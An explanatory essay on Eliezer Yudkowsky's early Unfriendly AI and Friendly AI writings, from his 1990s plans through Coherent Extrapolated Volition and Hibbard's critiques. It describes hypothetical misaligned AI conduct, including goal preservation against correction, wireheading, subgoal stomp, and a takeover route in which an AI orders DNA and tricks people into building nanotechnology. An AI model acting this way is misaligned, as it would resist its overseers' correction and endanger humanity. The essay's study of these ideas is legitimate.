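# Unfriendly AI: Eliezer Yudkowsky's early account of dangerous artificial intelligence

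## What "Unfriendly AI" meant and how Yudkowsky came to warn of it

Unfriendly AI means a powerful artificial intelligence that does great harm because its goals do not include human good, whether or not it bears people any ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, brought the term into use around 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had helped found in 2000. He contrasted it with Friendly AI, which reliably benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The capital F marks a technical term. Researchers now mostly call this problem alignment.

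In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted a superhuman machine as soon as anyone could build one. By about 2003 he believed that his own early design would have wiped out humanity.

### What the term covered

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length text by Yudkowsky that the institute launched that June, gives the first full definition of Friendly AI. It defines the term as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition still applies as the AI improves, perhaps far past the human level, so designers must not rely on the machine staying unintelligent or believing something false. Yudkowsky thought such tricks might work very well for a while but would then fail completely. He was defining outward behaviour, and did not require the machine to have anything like a human instinct for friendship.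 He also did not list forbidden acts. Most scenarios in which an AI kills a person would count as "unFriendly", as he then spelled it, but he allowed for extenuating circumstances, such as those of a doctor whose terminally ill patient asks to die.

Yudkowsky's obvious examples of unFriendly AI were the agents of *The Matrix* and Skynet in *Terminator 2*, but they were misleading. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), explained that film machines are hostile in human ways, even justifying themselves in speeches to the hero, and that human hostility is a complicated product of evolution that will not appear unprompted in source code. A programmer who guards against rebellion is therefore guarding against the wrong malfunction. *Creating Friendly AI* describes, almost in passing, the kind of case that came to define the term. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann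 Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity without bearing it any ill will.

The 2001 introduction used "hostile" and "unFriendly" as near synonyms. Yudkowsky had dropped hostility from the idea by the time of a later exchange about Unfriendly AI, which the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted with his replies. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", because it can find another use for the atoms in your body.

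This matters only if the machine is powerful, and Yudkowsky expected it to become a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every task. He planned to reach this through a "seed AI", which Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described as a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it passes the human level. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in game-playing and circuit design. A "hard takeoff" is a climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence within hours or weeks. The speed matters because a slow climb would leave people time to notice a bad goal and correct it.

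Yudkowsky had predecessors. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once people had built an ultraintelligent machine they would not have to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*). The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge named the event the Singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and described it as a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

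### As fast as possible, 1996 to 1999

Good's proviso about docility had no place in Yudkowsky's early plans. His essay of 1996, *Staring into the Singularity*, opens by asking what happens to the doubling of computer speeds once AIs are doing the research. That November he worked out the answer on a mailing list, in a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky's reply was arithmetic. Computing power doubles every two years; once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, and each doubling halves the calendar time that the next one needs:

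$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

By this calculation, computing power goes to infinity four years after machine researchers reach human level. This does not answer Hanson, because the sum works only if every doubling still takes two years of thought, which is what he had questioned. It also assumes that factories speed up along with the minds that design the chips.

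He was just as sure of his own part in the Singularity. In September 1998, he gave this reason why it would happen at all: "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

*The Plan to Singularity* turned this into a programme. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date for the project, with 2005 preferable. The technology he thought most likely to wipe out the human race was nanotechnology, and AI was the way to outrun it. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, a new industry would grow up around it, and a non-profit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the prototype and for the final project. The finished machine would improve itself to the point where it could "decide what to do next". He expected opposition too. Supporters should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed, and he considered moving the work to Australia or China.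 (Much later he would himself call for a halt to AI development.)

Yudkowsky left it to the machine to decide what to do. In a mailing-list post of December 1999, he explained that nobody would need to judge whether the AI was intelligent, since "the AI is a better judge than we are". The post is more tentative than his later descriptions of his young self would suggest. He conceded that nobody really knows what comes after, but said it is "probably better" than continuing with human minds until they blow themselves up. Someone could accept this gamble to avoid another catastrophe without holding any theory of ethics.

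### The argument for building any superintelligence

Yudkowsky did have a theory of ethics, though, and much of his argument depended on it. He set it out in 2008 in a series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog Hanson had started. In the posts he named his former selves by year, such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2000". The fullest version is in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

The argument starts from an admission of ignorance: perhaps life has a meaning and perhaps it has none. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero and no choice is better than another. Write *p* for the probability that life has meaning, and *U* for the value of an outcome if it does. The case for building a superintelligence rather than holding back is then

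$$p\,[U(\text{build}) - U(\text{hold back})] + (1-p)\,[0 - 0]$$

and the second term vanishes. One may therefore act as if life were known to be meaningful. Humans have argued about the meaning for 2,500 years without settling it, so the problem is presumably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it. Anyone who feared that the superintelligence would exterminate humanity faced a dilemma. Either extermination was the right thing to do, in which case there could be no complaint, or nothing was right, in which case there was no ground for objecting to the project either.

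In 2008 he thought the argument had too many flaws to count. One was that he had treated utility as a kind of substance that outcomes contain, so he took "meaningless" to mean zero utility. But the term cancels whenever all outcomes have equal utility, even if each is worth 100. A universe without a built-in purpose does not make all outcomes equally valuable to the people who live in it, most of whom would rather stay alive.

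The other flaw is the one that matters for Unfriendly AI. Even if there is a fact about what is right and a superintelligence discovers it, the machine still has to act on it. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind which derived a "should" would be bound by it, so completely that he never wrote this down as a premise. Philosophers call this kind of view moral internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges something to be right is already moved to do it. The view is somewhat plausible for humans, but his case needed it to hold for every mind that anyone could build.

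Yudkowsky later replied to this idea in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. A mind is a physical system, and for any system that does one thing after hearing a certain argument, one can specify another that hears the same argument and does something else. If a mind's assent shows up as a transistor putting out three volts at a given moment, an engineer could build a nearly identical mind in which that transistor puts out a different voltage. This shows that a mind unmoved by the argument is possible, but not that it is likely, so someone might still hope that the minds engineers actually build will respond to moral reasons. Yudkowsky's plan of the late 1990s needed a guarantee that they would, because by his own account he had wanted any superintelligence, by any method that looked as though it might work, preferably all of them at once.

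This reconstruction may be inaccurate. Yudkowsky wrote it from memory about a decade later, said he did not trust how he had pieced it together, and refused to reread his old work because it was too painful. Texts from the time do support the general attitude it describes. Yudkowsky (1999) opened *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* with the claim that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". The worked-out argument in the 2008 post is a better guide to what he came to reject than to what he wrote at the time.

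### From a patch to a full stop, 2000 to 2003

The Singularity Institute was founded on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki, its founders were Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), and its main purpose on its tax form was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" may date from slightly after the founding, since American non-profits file that form after the year it covers. The institute initially set out to build such an AI and only later began warning about what others might build.

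Yudkowsky's first doubt dates from about the same time. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. His initial answer was that in a meaningless universe there would be nothing wrong with ignoring them. But those people would then have a reason to oppose his project and support another, which would be a problem if life turned out to have meaning after all. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably didn't want to die either. So Yudkowsky began to ask how to give a machine a fallback morality in case it found none of its own, which he saw as a small fix.

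The record supports Yudkowsky's 2008 recollection fairly well, on both the date and the modest beginning. When he announced the first draft of "Friendly AI" in April 2001, he reminded his readers that the previous September he had taken "a bit of time off" from his main paper on AI design to write "a small subpaper". By April it had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the main paper.

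His account of 2001 matches his writing from that time less closely, because he had written down most parts of his later warning by June of that year. He remembers treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan while he gradually gave up his old view, and not yet thinking he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Yet in *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity", and that the harm from failure had no upper limit. *Creating Friendly AI* also includes the Riemann example, though an imagined sceptic raises it, and Yudkowsky answers that an AI which fully understood human judgements of friendliness might avoid the problem. *What is Friendly AI?* describes an AI whose fixed goal is to paint cars green, and which resists any attempt to make it paint them red.

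The same introduction showed no alarm about the difficulty. It described the effort of making an AI Friendly as small compared with making an AI at all, and gave the institute's belief that true AI could arrive within ten years, while admitting that this was not a cautious estimate. The strategy had hardly changed either. According to a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the institute's founding, a private team would now develop the seed AI, without open source. In 2008 Yudkowsky described this change as the one concession he made after discovering that AI could be dangerous. But the note gives another reason, that a better understanding of seed AI might make the job cheaper, and it keeps the old open-source strategy as "a valid fallback plan". Both details are good evidence for his harsher verdict on himself, that he kept finding new justifications for the plan he already had.

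By his account, the break came through an idea about what intelligence is. In 2002, he was writing a long paper on how human intelligence is organised. A reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that the AI he had in mind looked much the same, and Yudkowsky replied that a truly alien design would be too hard for human engineers. Then, as he tells it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that was neither a mind nor a product of evolution, and which forced a chosen outcome by constraining the events that led up to it. The device gave him a third example to generalise from, alongside human intelligence and natural selection. He saw all three as "optimization processes", which restrict the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes.

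The change of words affected which questions seemed worth asking. If one pictures an agent with goals, it is natural to wonder whether it will judge its goals wisely, or realise that its programmers meant something else. Those questions make little sense for a device that simply narrows down outcomes. Such a process can steer towards any target, and its power to steer does not make the target a good one. Looking back at his 1997 design, Yudkowsky concluded that it would have converted everything it could reach into generic tools: computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. A machine that is waiting to learn the purpose of everything gathers means that would serve any purpose, and if it never finds one, it goes on gathering.

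The date of this break is uncertain. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, puts it in late 2002, while LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* gives 2003, and he admitted that he was unsure of both the order of events and the years. A reader commenting on the post quoted a passage he had written on 9 December 2002, which said that he would gladly see researchers work on enhancing human intelligence, given at least a hundred million dollars a year, but that too few people cared and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader could not tell whether he wrote this before or after the break. It sounds like the earlier Yudkowsky, who always felt that time was short, so either the break came later that winter or his sense of urgency outlasted it.

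Yudkowsky says he gave up the belief that a good enough argument for taking a risk offers some protection from it. He had reasoned carefully that going ahead without full knowledge was the best choice available, and he now saw that the best choice could still kill everyone. He adopted the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." This was embarrassing to say among people trying to build general AI, who respected each other for writing code, or at least for being ready to write some once they had funding. He still meant to build a Friendly AI, but he had stopped claiming to know how.

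## Two proposals for a Friendly AI: the 2001 design and the 2004 goal

In June 2001 Yudkowsky thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI* is mainly a design for a mind whose goals stay good while it rewrites itself, with fairly little about what those goals should be. In 2004 he wrote a shorter text about the goal itself. Between the two, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found the weak point of the design, and he later found some weak points of the goal.

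### A machine that wants to be corrected

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Friendship *content* is the problem of getting an AI to make a given decision correctly. *Acquisition* is the problem of building an AI that can learn what Friendliness is, and *structure* is the problem of building one that wants to learn it. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because every AI project has to work out how a machine acquires and corrects concepts, and a machine that cannot do this will never be intelligent enough to need Friendliness. General progress in AI would therefore supply the ability to learn about ethics, but not the desire to.

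Yudkowsky cared little about content because programmers will almost certainly make mistakes about ethics, and an AI that wants to find those mistakes can repair them. With a good enough structure, he thought, someone answering the AI's questions on gut instinct might end up with the same Friendly AI as an expert would. For working content he assumed "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI causes nobody pain, death or alteration against their will and tries to fulfil people's requests. He took this idea to its limit in the "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space and makes killing someone without permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

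The structure rests on the difference between a supergoal, which the AI wants for itself, and a subgoal, which it wants only because it expects it to serve another goal. Yudkowsky gave a small worked example. A mind is deciding whether to bring about A. It rates A at 23.75 and not-A at 8.94, so A has a net value of 14.81. Suppose that some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, and that A will not happen otherwise. E then inherits a value of

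$$0.83 \times (23.75 - 8.94) = 12.29$$

Now something that A was expected to bring about becomes less desirable, and A's rating drops to 19. Nothing about E has changed, yet its value falls too:

$$0.83 \times (19 - 8.94) = 8.35$$

E has no value of its own. If A lost its advantage over not-A, E and every subgoal further down the chain would be worth nothing, and the mind would drop them. The mind's choices therefore depend on its beliefs (the 83%) and its supergoals. Experience corrects the beliefs. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and thinks fire makes sponges wet will burn one and learn that it was wrong. But nothing in the arithmetic corrects a supergoal, so an error in one passes into every plan, and greater intelligence only makes those plans more effective.

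Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the supergoals provisional. Under "external reference semantics", the AI treats the goals its programmers gave it as evidence about the right goals, much as it would treat a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature. It assigns each supergoal a probability and can conceive that a later version of itself will have better ones. "Shaper/anchor semantics" describes how the AI would improve its goals. Shapers are the principles that lead people to prefer one morality to another, such as consistency and freedom from bias. The AI uses them to revise its goals, and uses people's actual statements and decisions as anchors to keep the revisions from drifting. "Causal validity semantics" deals with errors made in creating the AI. The AI models the process that created it and judges which causes in that process were valid. For example, it should disown a goal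 that came from a typing mistake.

All this was meant to remove a danger that he described in 2001. Some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they arise under many different supergoals. Examples are self-improvement, turning the Solar System into computing hardware, and preserving one's present goals, since a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. An AI built to his design would aim to protect the truth or validity of its goals and would have no reason to protect their current wording. He concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem", but that conclusion depends on whether anyone can tell a machine what "valid" means.

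### Which failures to expect

The book uses the term "subgoal stomp" for cases where a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve, as when an AI takes the Solar System apart to settle the Riemann Hypothesis. Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. In one, the AI might not look far enough ahead to notice that dismantling the Solar System would harm its inhabitants. He proposed some crude checks against this, such as having the AI think hard about any action that affects a large amount of matter. He added that an AI clever enough to dismantle the Solar System would be clever enough to see what was wrong with doing so, and that smaller mistakes would show up first in the laboratory.

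Alternatively, the programmers might make solving the hypothesis itself the supergoal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for the sake of something else, and do not want it if six billion people must die for it. Programmers who copy that desire into a machine without its context leave out everything that limited it. In a footnote, he gave the smaller example of a traffic-control AI that treats congestion as bad in itself and starts running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It does this because it has never considered that running over pedestrians is bad, not because it is fanatical. The footnote somewhat undermines his reassurance about clever machines, because noticing that people will die only stops an AI whose goals already give those people some weight.

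In "wireheading", the other failure, the AI comes to value the sign of success more than success itself. For example, an AI with a counter that records how many goals it has achieved might consume whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers. Yudkowsky thought the usual argument for this rested on several fallacies. If signs always displaced the things they stood for, the AI would next prefer *believing* that the counter was high to its being high, and so on without end. His better point was that an AI judges possible futures by the goals it has now. When it imagines a future with a full counter and neglected goals, it reacts with "Uh oh", not the "Oh boy!" that objectors expect. This seems right for an AI that already has goals about the outside world. It is less reassuring if the AI gets its goals through training by reward, because it may have learned to want a high counter.

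Yudkowsky spent more pages on failures that he did *not* expect. In one example, somebody punches a young AI in the nose. The AI might decide to stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. To hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that people can be opponents, as in chess, and that retaliation changes how others behave. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them the reflex. People often told him that an AI would find revenge useful and so build the reflex into itself for efficiency. He replied that humans need ready-made responses because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, whereas a processor taking two billion steps a second can work out the case for hitting back each time. An instinct would make the AI perhaps 1% faster, probably much less, and would also trigger when revenge defeated the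 AI's own purposes, so an AI pursuing those purposes should not adopt it.

Yudkowsky argued similarly about selfishness and the lust for power. Natural selection works on individuals, so evolved minds put themselves at the centre. It even favours sincere self-deception, because the candidate for tribal chief who truly overrates himself can make the best promises without lying. A goal system centred on the self is "something that's added to a mind", and an AI that lacks it has nothing to suppress and no reason to rebel. This argument works well for minds that engineers write from scratch but is weaker for machines that learn from people, as Yudkowsky partly recognised. He noted that a fairly stupid AI, when attacked, might pick up "punch back" from its memories of human literature, or else burst into tears and accuse its attacker of no longer loving it.

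Yudkowsky dismissed these fears but wanted designers to assume the worst about nearly everything else. He compared the problem to planning a toll bridge, where a conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineering plan assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will improve slowly, depend on the human economy and be possible to unplug. A cautious designer of Friendly AI assumes a hard takeoff, an AI with its own advanced nanotechnology, buggy hardware, thoughts that the AI could hide if it tried, and programmers who make fundamental philosophical errors. If there are millions of AIs, the designer assumes that a single unFriendly one can do severe damage. Yudkowsky also thought that, given the number of lives at stake, a 0.1% chance of a superintelligence deserved about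 as much attention as the certainty of an AI running a city's traffic.

Yet he expected Friendliness to take at least ten times fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the AI.

### Hibbard's critique of 2003

The institute had condensed the book into a short set of guidelines, which Hibbard (2003) examined in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. The guidelines required the AI to judge whether causes were "valid", respect the "programmers' intentions" and recognise when a goal was "mistaken". Hibbard found no rigorous standard for any of these, either in the guidelines or in the longer texts behind them. The book's definition of Friendliness required the AI to sort human minds into layers (what everyone shares, what varies by degree, and individual personality) and to work out a form of altruism from the layers below personality. Only a superintelligence could do that, and until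 the AI became one, it would learn by whatever values its programmers chose.

Hibbard asked who would employ the programmers. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to corporations and governments, which would interpret the undefined words to mean profit or military power. He thought that only a broad public movement and a government agency to monitor AI development could stop them, whereas the 2001 book had opposed regulation.

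Yudkowsky replied the next day and conceded the point about definitions, calling the book "confessedly incomplete". A finished theory, he wrote, would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He conceded nothing about politics, and wrote that people fighting over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it values that fairly represent humanity, and that anyone who didn't would get a machine that ignored its instructions and destroyed the world.

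This argument doesn't account for someone who has the skill and uses it selfishly. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean". That is a guess about character, and Hibbard, in his reply, was not prepared to rest public safety on it. He compared AI with nuclear power, where government workers check designs and the public had decided to stop building plants. Later that month Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard said his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, though he also sent the institute a draft.

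Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had followed Hibbard's exchange with Yudkowsky, thought their real disagreement was about how quickly AI would develop. In his view, an agency would have little to inspect if one project leapt to superintelligence after a brilliant insight, but the ownership of AI and the laws governing it would matter a great deal if true AI arrived gradually.

### What humanity would decide

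Yudkowsky published "Collective Volition", his answer to what a Friendly AI should do, in June 2004. He announced it in the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), joking that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would "assume the entire human species is okay with this".

By 2004 he was much more pessimistic about the engineering. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) ranked choosing a good goal as a problem of only middling difficulty. The hard part was designing any framework of goals "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". In 2001 he had thought that only gross stupidity would produce the Riemann catastrophe, but now he worried most about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers".

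The central idea is that a person's *volition* can differ from his *decision*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is A, but his volition is B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky then extended the idea to account for the kind of person someone hopes to become. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That better Fred would be horrified by the murder, so the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

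Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, the AI predicts what all living people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also predicts how they would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", since people don't form their opinions in isolation. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present-day person.

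Wishes cohere when many people's volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly object. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where people diverge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

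None of this is a list of values, and Yudkowsky was scathing about such lists. Suppose we write everything that people care about as a sum of separate drives, 245 of them for the sake of argument:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

A programmer who wants to give the AI ten commandments can at best transfer $U_1$ to $U_{10}$. The AI will then sacrifice the other 235 wherever that helps with the ten. It may, for instance, protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. A list also preserves its author's moral mistakes forever. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would tell them to extrapolate beyond their present selves and include everyone else, rather than put in their own principles, so he thought he should do the same.

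He therefore called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure. It would first work out what procedure humanity would want in its place, and might then replace itself with a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. For the same reason, he proposed pooling everyone's volitions rather than having the AI serve each person separately. A collective process can hand control to individuals later, but separate individual processes cannot change the rules under which they interact, so any error in those rules would be permanent.

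Yudkowsky left a note in the text saying that it had gone out of date in two days. He had confused the starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in. The rules about how much agreement the AI needs belonged mostly to the description of the pleasant world. Applying them to the starting procedure too could make it nearly impossible to escape from the programmers' first attempt. On 12 June he added a correction on a mailing list, saying that the question was what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, which is broader than what it would *want*. An AI that treats human wants as something external to satisfy could succeed by altering people until they were easy to please. He meant the AI to regard its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's.

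### When people do not agree

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that the new theory no longer relied on undefined words like "valid" and "good", but he doubted that it would produce an answer. The AI can only predict a range of possible futures, and there may be no single collective volition that holds across the range. He asked how the AI's planned shutdown in that case would stop anybody else from building a superintelligence by other means. This seems the most damaging of his points, because a safe shutdown protects the world from only one machine, and Yudkowsky had told his readers not to get drawn into politics. Hibbard also did not expect the institute to win a race against Google or the Department of Defense. If it did, he thought, the government would take over the project, much as it had tried to suppress a Wisconsin professor's encryption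 device in 1977.

Hibbard's other objections are weaker. He argued that extrapolation is only prediction, which any intelligent machine does, so it has no place in a theory of Friendliness. But a machine can predict how people would change under either hypnosis or education, and CEV attempts to specify which of these changes count. He also complained that the theory assumed a "final" state of humanity, though Yudkowsky had written that he did not expect people to use CEV forever. Hibbard preferred his own proposal, to reward an AI for human happiness.

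*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an Alignment Forum encyclopaedia entry by Ruby, pedrochaves and colleagues, still lists doubt about convergence among the main problems. In 2004 Yudkowsky gave some reasons for hope. He argued that many quarrels rest on factual errors or poor thinking, which extrapolation would remove, and that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. This was a conjecture about human psychology, and he had little or no evidence for it. His safer answer was that "coherent" describes only the parts of the result on which the AI may act, however few there are, so the AI can do less for people when they agree on less.

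People might also agree on something dreadful. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people care about fairness, and that the other 80% vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He admitted that this was "a real possibility" but still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he regarded doing so as taking over the world. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. Even that troubled him, since a judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the world of 2000.

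Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, kept the core of the proposal. The AI extrapolates what all living people would want if they had more knowledge, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, and it acts only where they would predictably agree. For example, it would save them from being turned into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings. He no longer recommended CEV for the first superintelligence, however, because terms like "extrapolate a human" are too complicated to get right at the first attempt. He thought the first machine should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that people could agree in advance to use the second for CEV.

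Yudkowsky now had a procedure for dealing with a selfish majority. The extrapolated volition of the project's contributors gets a single yes-or-no vote on the result of extrapolating all humanity's volition. If the answer is no, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. The contributors' volition then votes again, and the AI shuts down if the answer is still no. This gives the contributors a veto, which is a retreat from the principle that they deserve no more say than anyone else.

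A reader commenting on Arbital also questioned the starting point, equal weight for every living person, which Yudkowsky had defended as the obvious arrangement for people who want to avoid a fight. The reader replied that one could as easily count the dead, future generations or all creatures with a volition to extrapolate, or weight people by their present influence. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they seem a poor way to prevent conflict.

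In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note conceding a more technical point to a critic, Thomas Cederborg. One way to combine conflicting volitions is to let them bargain, on the understanding that if talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the breakdown of talks is then worth

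$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is worse than nothing, so they would hand over the entire future for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator. He thought that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV.

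## The 2008 argument and the dispute over smiling faces

Yudkowsky wrote his texts of 2001 and 2004 for people who already took superintelligence seriously. In 2006 he drafted an introduction for everyone else, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which became a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wanted people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. In June 2006 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he could hardly think of a positive proposal in the older book that he still considered correct. The chapter argues that a powerful AI will probably be fatal unless someone deliberately builds it to be safe, but it contains no design for a Friendly AI. Its main example of a well-meant design that fails is Hibbard's.

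### The argument of the chapter

People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky argued that this works because evolution has made human minds nearly alike. If an emotion depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ would have all ten. Natural selection therefore cannot build complex machinery until nearly everyone has the parts. An AI does not share this ancestry. Human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. But people find it hard not to imagine an AI as a person. Yudkowsky cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996), who told people stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The subjects still tended to think of it in human terms, though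 less so than subjects who heard the same stories about God.

Engineers will not choose at random from this space of possible minds, so its size alone can't be used to predict which ones they will build. Yudkowsky concluded only that a benevolent AI is a small target and that anyone who expects to hit it needs a specific reason. Similarly, a civil engineer picks a bridge design whose strength she can calculate rather than arguing that bridges in general tend to stay up.

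Yudkowsky also warned against the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the argument that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This leaves out whether the machine would want to bake them. The fallacy is as common among pessimists ("an AI could wipe us out, so we must not build one") as among optimists ("an AI could cure diseases, so we must"). Yudkowsky saw the same mistake in the claim that Friendly AI is impossible because a clever machine could rewrite any rule in its own code. The machine could, but it would need a motive. As an analogy, he said he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder.

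He expected the machine's power to arrive suddenly, and compared it with the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a control rod until each fission caused 1.0006 more on average. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so 1,200 generations passed in two minutes, and because

$$1.0006^{1200} \approx 2$$

the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Even that was slow only because a few of the neutrons emerge late. Without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Now suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements. One improvement then produces about 1,667 in all (1 ÷ 0.0006) and the process dies out. At 1.0006 it can go on growing. Researchers might therefore add to a machine steadily for years, see little happen, and then see a great deal. The comparison shows that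 steady work *can* have a sudden effect, but gives no reason to think that the figure for AI is near 1 or stays constant, and critics would dispute this at length.

Yudkowsky described how a program could come to act on the physical world. A mind a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds. He imagined it learning to design proteins, emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and paying or tricking somebody into mixing the vials that came back. The mixture would form a crude molecular machine that could build better ones, and within about a week the AI would have tools that could take the Solar System apart. He stressed that this was only the route he happened to have thought of. If such an AI's goal gave no weight to people, it would treat their bodies as raw material, a point he made with the remark about atoms that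 he later repeated to Caplan.

The conclusion rests on the claims that intelligence does not bring human motives with it and that an indifferent machine with enough power over matter is deadly. The second claim needs a condition that Yudkowsky did not spell out, which is that the machine's goal must be hard to satisfy. A machine with an easily satisfied goal has little use for the Solar System. The cheesecake point is a rule of argument and favours neither side. The reactor comparison only makes the matter more urgent, since an AI that took fifty years to reach the same power with the same goals might be just as deadly.

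### Wrong goals and wrong code

Someone who accepts all this and tries to build a Friendly AI can still fail. Yudkowsky used the term *philosophical* failure for building the wrong thing, so that the AI would benefit nobody even if it worked perfectly. His example was an AI with the goal of establishing communism. He wrote that the early communists were mostly idealists who expected workers to be happier, work shorter hours and own more under communism. That was a factual prediction, and an AI with the goal of making workers happier could discover that it was false. Similarly, programmers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth could build an AI that discovered otherwise, provided they understood inference. An AI with communism itself as its goal would learn the same facts and still try to establish communism, because its programmers had treated a means to workers' happiness as the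 goal.

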